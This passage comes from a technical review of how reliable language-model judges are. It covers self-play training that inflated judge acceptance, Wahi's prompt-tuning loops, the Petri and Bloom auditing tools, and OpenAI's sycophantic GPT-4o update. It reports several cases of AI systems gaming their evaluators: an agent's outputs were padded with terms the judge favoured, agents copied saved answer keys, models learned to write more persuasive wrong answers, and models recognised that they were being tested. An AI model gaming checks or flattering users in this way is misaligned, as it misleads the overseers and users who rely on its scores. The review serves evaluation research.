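The gap is the share of all answers that the judge wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. In the airline's table of 200 conversations, a is 0.65, the false-positive rate is 34/70 and the false-negative rate is 4/130. The formula gives 0.35 × 34/70 − 0.65 × 4/130 = 0.17 − 0.02 = 0.15, which matches the difference between the acceptance rates.

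Since the false-positive rate can't exceed 1 and the false-negative rate can't be below 0, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, which is 0.35 for the airline. If training taught the assistant to get a positive result from the estimator every time without improving its service, the estimate would be 100% and the staff's figure 65%.

The ceiling follows from arithmetic, because no acceptance rate can exceed 100%, although Zhou calls it "falsifiable". The experiments can show how close the gap comes to the ceiling, and whether accuracy stays steady enough for developers to calculate the ceiling before training. The table gives four cases.

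| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B, questions about common misconceptions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

When accuracy was already high, there were few wrong answers for the judge to accept, so there was little room for a gap even if the judge missed mistakes. In the third row, which comes from a single run, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training.

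Zhou also suggests ranking settings by risk before training, using the false-positive rate multiplied by 1 − a, which is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted. This share is 0.51 for the first row of the table and 0.17 for the airline, so by this measure the airline is much less exposed, though not safe.

### What happened to J

At the start of self-play, the judge accepted 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, a J of 0.31. After training, it still accepted 96% of right answers but also accepted 91% of wrong ones, and J had fallen to 0.06. These figures come from the run with the smallest change. J stayed above zero throughout, which is the theoretical condition for learning, but the judge lost most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

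The theory assumes that a judge accepts all wrong answers equally often. That assumption failed here because training made the more convincing wrong answers more common. The J of 0.31 is also pooled across all questions, so it may overstate the signal within each question.

Flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the judge than it seems. In Zhou's control experiment, which differed only in preferring answers that matched the key, accuracy rose by just three percentage points. Under the formula for GRPO, learning with the initial judge would be about 28% as fast as with a perfect one, which would have added less than a point here. DPO is a different method, so this is only a rough guide, but so short a run was unlikely to produce much improvement.

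In the control run, which used the answer key as the reward, the gap changed by less than 0.01. When the judge's verdict was the reward instead, the acceptance rate rose by 14 points in the same comparison. Both runs used the same training method, so the inflation came from optimising against the judge.

### Larger judges and a panel of three

A different judge might have caught the errors that Qwen3-4B missed. Zhou had four other models score the same answers from before and after training. The last row shows a panel that accepts an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B all accept it.

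| Judge | False-positive rate, before | After | J, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (trained against) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Panel of three | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

All of them became much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the training had used only Qwen3-4B's verdicts. Qwen3-14B did best but still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. For Llama and the panel, about half of the fall in J came from rejecting more right answers, so more convincing wrong answers explain only part of their fall.

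The panel's main problem was that each judge had become too lenient. Even if the three had erred independently, they would together have accepted 47% of the wrong answers. Shared errors raised this to 55%, hardly better than Llama's 57% on its own. Over three training runs the panel's average was 65%.

Using a panel of judges as the reward didn't help either. When Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges at once, accuracy did not change, but the share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that training, rose from 56% to 85%.

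Zhou gives a general argument for why voting fails. If every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, so is any panel in which an extra vote to accept can never cause a rejection, whether it requires a majority or unanimity. A model that learns to write more plausible errors therefore gets more of them past every such panel. The argument assumes that the judges respond to the same signs of plausibility. A panel member with different evidence, such as access to the booking system, need not follow this pattern.

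### Answering before judging

Telling the judge to be careful had a limited effect. Zhou instructed it to solve each problem independently before scoring and to reject the answer when uncertain. On the 128 test questions, this lowered the post-training false-positive rate from 0.89 to 0.72.

A small change to the procedure worked far better. The judge could still see the model's answer, but it had to write its own first and accept the model's only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 0.012, or about one wrong answer accepted in this small sample. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the same procedure gave a rate of 0.035.

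A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate is at most its own error rate. Qwen3-4B's error rate on these questions was about 0.07. With the careful instruction, its false-positive rate was still ten times that limit. Either the judge had not solved the problems first, or the answer it was shown had influenced its solutions.

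Zhou attributes the improvement to the early commitment alone, but the acceptance rule also changed. Under the careful instruction, the judge could give any score after working on the problem, while under the new procedure it had to reject any mismatch. An experiment that imposed the matching rule but let the judge study the model's answer first would separate the two effects.

Hiding the model's answer altogether worked about equally well. On all 1,319 questions, the judge then accepted 97% of right answers and about 1% of wrong ones, both before and after self-play, for a J of 0.96. Zhou also used this version as the training reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers, so no gap developed. Accuracy again stayed flat.

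This remedy depends on a judge that can do the task. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only 21% as the assistant, because Zhou had suppressed the assistant's reasoning. The judge was in effect supplying an answer key, and a developer with such a judge could often use its answers directly.

Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and selected the one a judge rated highest, with hidden unit tests as the reference. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, the gap between its scores and the test results grew from 0.20 for a single program to 0.59 for the best of 16, while the share of programs that passed the tests hardly changed. Requiring this judge to commit to its own solution first widened the gap slightly, to 0.64, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same requirement cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge.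 A 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

The results for other models varied. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and not at all in the other two. Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers strictly from the start and showed a weaker effect. All these models are small by current standards, and the largest gaps needed an artificial restriction on reasoning. The same conditions could arise naturally when a stronger model works on problems near the limit of its ability, but the experiments don't measure how often.

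### Committing first in a conversation

Many airline conversations have a right outcome, even though most have no single right reply. Before reading the transcript, the airline's judge could look up the customer's fare and write down the refund due and the flights that qualify for a free change. It could then compare these with the final state of the booking. If three flights qualify, the judge should list all three, because if it listed only one it would reject two good outcomes. This procedure is close to Zhou's, and its accuracy depends on how often the judge misreads the fare rules.

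For tone, clarity or helpfulness, the judge could commit in advance only to criteria. Liu and colleagues tested something like this, though for a different purpose. Their gold judge wrote criteria for each request without seeing any answer, and a smaller judge applied them. The smaller judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 0.42 to 0.61 without further training, and from 0.88 to 0.90 after further training. Models trained on the smaller judge's scores still ended in the same decline. Writing criteria in advance fixes what the judge must assess, but the judge has to read a reply to decide whether it meets them, so persuasive wording can still affect the decision.

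The criteria may also leave out things that matter. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger training judge, the held-out panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to things an answer should contain, and little to things it should avoid.

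An airline could also commit to prohibitions, such as those on promising a refund that the fare rules forbid or confirming a change that the booking system has rejected. A judge could check both against the airline's records, but it would still be a matter of opinion whether a reply was needlessly long or unclear. Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding negative criteria as a next step, and Zhou leaves committed criteria for open-ended answers to future work.

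## Reports from working systems

Developers of working systems usually discover an estimator's failures by accident, whereas a researcher running a stress experiment provokes them and has a reference ready to measure them. Three sets of reports describe what developers found: one from an engineer whose loops rewrite the instructions of AI agents, one from Anthropic on tools in which one model tests another, and one from OpenAI on a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days.

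In all three cases, the people responsible for the system also wrote the reports and chose what to include. Failures that nobody noticed are missing, so the reports can't show how common such failures are. The reports on the agents and on ChatGPT also have no control group, such as the same loop without its safeguards or the same update without its new reward, so they are good evidence that a failure happened but weaker evidence of why. Anthropic ran controlled comparisons of parts of its tools, but none that tested whether the tools lead to better decisions about models.

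### An agent that learned the judge's vocabulary

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running automatic loops, most of them for reviewing contracts. Each loop edits the written instructions of an agent but doesn't change the underlying language model. Another model reads the cases the agent failed and proposes an edit. The loop then retests the agent and keeps the edit if the pass rate hasn't fallen.

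In the policy-review tests, human contract reviewers recorded whether each clause broke the policy, which passage was at fault, and why. A program compared the agent's verdict and passage with theirs, and a language model judged whether the agent's reason meant the same as the reviewer's. The language model is the estimator here, and the reviewers are the external judge. In the early loops, the estimator's score determined which edits were kept.

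In one case, the model proposing edits found that the judge favoured certain standard terms, so it made the agent begin every reason with a fixed preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent had become no better at finding faulty clauses. Wahi doesn't give the counts behind these figures. No policy test has more than 19 cases, so 23.1% within one test must be 3 out of 13, but no whole number out of 13 gives 80.0%. The two rates therefore probably cover different numbers of cases, and the size of the increase is uncertain.

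New cases scored by the same judge might not have exposed the trick. The warning sign was that scores from sources other than the judge did not change.

The reference labels can also be wrong. The software that loaded the reviewers' decisions recorded a clause as acceptable whenever a particular phrase was missing, even when the reviewer had written the opposite. One agent correctly flagged a contract that lacked required tax clauses, but the judge followed the false label and marked the agent's answer wrong. The loop then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. A more accurate judge would not have helped, since this one applied the label correctly.

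In other runs, the agents could open files and found saved test results that contained the expected answers, which they copied. One agent scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contracts this way, but only 32 without access to the files. Wahi noticed the copying because the answer key for one case wrongly listed an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would produce.

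Wahi now plants such "canary" cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. The airline could add a test customer whose recorded "correct" outcome is a flight that doesn't exist. An assistant that books that flight has probably had access to the recorded answers.

### Six rounds of tuning a judge

A separate loop adjusted the instructions of a judge that rated software repositories from 1 to 5 for qualities such as readability and robustness. Here the judge is the estimator, and the reference labels determine which instructions count as better. Senior engineers agreed on scores for 15 of the 54 repositories. A second model, adjusted until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, labelled the other 39. Each round, the loop compared the judge's scores with the labels, analysed the mismatches and changed the instructions. The counts in this table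 are calculated from Wahi's percentages.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Repositories matched | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original instructions | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limit for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limit for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
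| 6 | Reasons written before scores | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Wahi concludes that rewording the criteria did not help and that only constraining the order of the output did. The explanation is plausible, because a model that writes its score first can only justify it afterwards. But the gain is five repositories over round 5 and three over the original instructions. If five repositories changed and each was equally likely to change either way, all five would change in the same direction 6% of the time. Any changes in the other direction would make the result less convincing.

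The same instructions had reached 80% agreement (12 matches) on the 15 repositories used for tuning. If those 15 are among the 54, only 16 of the other 39 (41%) matched. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and Wahi attributes it to overfitting, a common result of reusing labels.

However, the labels changed along with the repositories. The engineers scored the 15, and a model scored the 39. The judge may have learned peculiarities of the first group, or the second group's labels may contain more errors. New scores from the engineers for some of the 39 would help to separate the two explanations. (The paper also gives the size of the tuning subset as ten in one place, in which case agreement on the rest would be 45%.)

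In an early version of this loop, the model proposing changes replaced all of the judge's scoring criteria with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without scores, and the program silently filled in a 3 for each missing score. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because the human scores were closer to 3 than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s. So the loop chose the placeholder as the best version, even though a judge that gives everything a 3 can't distinguish good interactions from bad ones.

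### Programmed checks with a veto

Wahi recommends treating the judge as an adviser and giving fixed programmed checks the power to overrule it. In the revised system, the models that diagnose failures, draft edits and review them have no tools and can't apply anything. A program first rejects any edit that

- adds more than one example,
- changes more than two instructions (five for an approved restructuring),
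- tells the agent to read files, search or run commands, or
- breaks the required output format.

A reviewing model then reads the edits that passed the program's checks. It can reject any of them but can't reinstate an edit that failed. Finally, the system tests the agent again and undoes the edit if the pass rate on the training cases falls. In tests with at least 20 cases, some cases stay hidden from the models that diagnose, draft and review.

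Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 iterations. Six were edits that lowered the pass rate after the reviewing model had approved them, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that reading an edit is a poor way to predict its effect.

The total probably overstates what the checks prevented. Two edits failed because they added too many examples, but the drafting model's guidelines allowed three while the program allowed one. Another of the 13 is the placeholder incident, in which, by Wahi's account, an automatic gate let the placeholder through and a person caught it.

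The checks are fixed, but some of the numbers they use still come from a judge. For free-form contract work, a language model decides whether each case passes, so its verdicts determine whether an edit survives the rule "undo the edit if the pass rate falls". The vocabulary trick could have met every programmed condition, since it needed no tools, kept the format and raised the pass rate. Only the reviewing model could have stopped it, and Wahi acknowledges that this model has the same weaknesses as any other judge. A check against the airline's booking system is stronger because it doesn't depend on a judge's verdict.

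Wahi's best evidence that an improvement carried over to new cases comes from a set of 100, with 81 used for training and 19 held back. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on the held-back cases. The held-back gain amounts to only two cases, and repeating an unchanged test often moved the result by one. All the systems used models from a single family, and the data aren't public. A companion paper is to compare the system with another optimiser.

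### Petri: one model tests another

Wahi's loops use scores to change the agent, while Anthropic's auditing tools use them to look for bad behaviour in a model that is already trained. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a tool in which an "auditor" model converses with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tools. A researcher gives the auditor a short brief, called a seed instruction. For the airline, the researcher might instruct the auditor to pose as a passenger with a non-refundable ticket and press for a promise of a refund. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 qualities, such as deception of the user.

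The judge model makes the estimates, and the researchers who read the transcripts are the external judges. The auditor adapts its approach to the tested model's replies, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation if an approach fails. The judge model scores the conversation only after it has ended, so the scores don't guide the auditor. They influence later tests through the researchers, who sort the transcripts by score, read the most striking ones and revise their seed instructions.

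In this arrangement, people make the final decision, but the judge's scores determine most of what they read. If the judge misses a type of misbehaviour, transcripts containing it get low scores and people rarely open them. Anthropic advises users to also review a representative sample by hand, which would reveal such gaps.

The 2025 document compares Petri's judges with one another and with themselves, but gives no correlation between their scores and human labels. When the same judge scored transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. OpenAI's o4-mini tended to give either a 1 or a 10. GPT-5 rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than other judges did, but mostly agreed with those judges about the remaining models.

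In the pilot study of 14 models, Anthropic used five models as both auditors and judges and averaged the scores across all 25 auditor-judge combinations. With 111 seed instructions, this produced 2,775 scores for each tested model. Averaging reduces the influence of any one judge's preferences but does not remove errors that all five share.

Anthropic warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because many of the seed instructions aren't designed to provoke the behaviour being measured, and recommends using the scores to compare models. But if GPT-5 were the only judge, its apparent leniency towards models from its own family would distort those comparisons.

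### Bloom and its 40 labelled transcripts

A second tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), provides the best comparison with human labels. It measures one chosen behaviour across many scenarios. Models write the scenarios, play the user and score the resulting conversations from 1 to 10. The main figure is usually the share of conversations that score 7 or more.

The researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had at least 11 models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores agreed most closely with the human labels (rank correlation 0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75). The researchers finished the judge's instructions before labelling these transcripts, so unlike in Wahi's loop, the instructions weren't tuned to the labels.

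The correlation of 0.86 is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.93. The researchers also chose transcripts from the whole range of scores, which makes them easier to rank. With forty transcripts, there are only three or four per behaviour, too few to show how well the judge recognises each behaviour. Gupta and colleagues add that the two leading models had an advantage because the instructions were refined by studying those models' mistakes.

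A rank correlation can't validate a fixed threshold of 7, so Gupta and colleagues also sorted the scores into low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 and the people agreed most often in the low and high groups. In a few cases one gave a low score and the other a high one, but the researchers found no common cause.

Another test needed no human labels. The researchers instructed a model to show one of ten quirks, such as flattery, and hid this instruction from the judge. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the same model without the instruction for nine of the ten quirks. For the tenth, self-promotion, the researchers read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much. The test shows that Bloom detects large, deliberate differences, but the differences between successive versions of an airline's assistant would usually be much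 smaller.

Bloom's judge, like Petri's, scores finished conversations, and another model summarises the results. The model playing the user ends the conversation before the turn limit if, by its own estimate, it has provoked the behaviour. The 40 labels test the judge's scores but not this estimate.

Gupta and colleagues advise against using Bloom to check whether a task was really completed, because the judge may be unable to tell.

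### What later versions changed

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), a classifier therefore checks each of the auditor's actions before the tested model sees the result. If an action looks unrealistic, the classifier sends it back to the auditor for rewriting. From this version on, one model's verdict affects the probes during the test, but it covers only the auditor's realism, not the tested model's behaviour.

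Anthropic also made the existing seed instructions more realistic and added 70 new ones, for a total of 181. Before it added the new ones, the classifier and the revisions together cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the revisions alone. Anthropic had specifically tried to reduce cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. A model can suspect a test without writing so, and Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much this unstated awareness fell.

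The changes also affected a score that they were not meant to improve. Several models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, probably in part because the test had become weaker. When the staff read the transcripts, they found that the more realistic scenarios introduced temptations later and less obviously, so some models likely missed them. From the judge's scores alone, the drop could have looked like better behaviour.

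Three judges from different companies scored the Petri 2.0 transcripts, but the release reports no new comparison with human labels. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used the known source of each transcript as the reference, so the correct answer didn't depend on anyone's opinion. They showed a judge one transcript from Petri and one from real use, and asked which was the test. The judge chose wrongly in 4.6% of pairs at first, and in 32.8% after the auditor received real system prompts, tool definitions and program code. A judge that couldn't tell the transcripts apart would be wrong half the time.

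This result comes from 50 programming audits, and the real transcripts came from one author's work. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often the tested model cheated. When they asked the judge to rate the realism of single transcripts, it sometimes confidently classified real conversations as tests, so they prefer the paired comparison.

Anthropic has used Petri in assessing every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Petri's third version lets users modify the auditor and the tested model separately, and an add-on runs the tests inside the software that surrounds the model in real use. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. The transfer addresses the concern that a developer was grading its own models with its own tool, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate.

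Bloom is now part of Petri. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, Bloom writes the seed instructions and scoring criteria, and Petri's auditor and judge do the rest. The 0.86 correlation was measured with Bloom's original judging instructions, so the combined tool needs its own comparison with human labels.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. Within days, OpenAI published *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published a second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. Willison (2025), a technology blogger, called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a system outage.

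OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The estimator that drove training was therefore the whole combination, which now included users' immediate approval. In the training experiments described earlier, a small model learned to mislead simulated users when it was trained on their approval, whereas the April update used ratings from real users.

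OpenAI ran three checks before the release. Offline tests, in which the model answers stored questions, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were more about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of its release tests measured it.

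The staff's impressions conflicted with the A/B results, and OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. OpenAI says its A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies, and patterns of use. The thumbs ratings are the same kind of signal that the update had added to the reward, so this part of the A/B test was not independent of what training had rewarded. The testers, whom OpenAI overruled, had judged by a different standard.

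The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI can report firsthand what it added to the reward, what the tests and testers indicated, and why it went ahead, but its explanation of what caused the sycophancy is much less certain. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change looked beneficial alone, but together they may have produced the sycophancy. It believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the users' ratings probably amplified the effect. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some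 cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

The rollback can't show what effect the users' ratings had, because it removed all the changes at once. To isolate that effect, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the ratings and compare the two models. Neither account describes such an experiment or gives figures for the offline and A/B results.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results are good. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to the process. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release and to publish the known limitations of each update.

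Another remedy in the first account is to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may discourage flattery that pleases people only briefly, but it still relies on satisfaction, which Bodhwani and colleagues found to be a poor guide to task success.

Under the new rules, testers' impressions can stop a release, but one correct warning doesn't show how reliable those impressions are. Testers may also have felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. To estimate their false-alarm rate, OpenAI would need a record of what testers said before each earlier release, including the successful ones.
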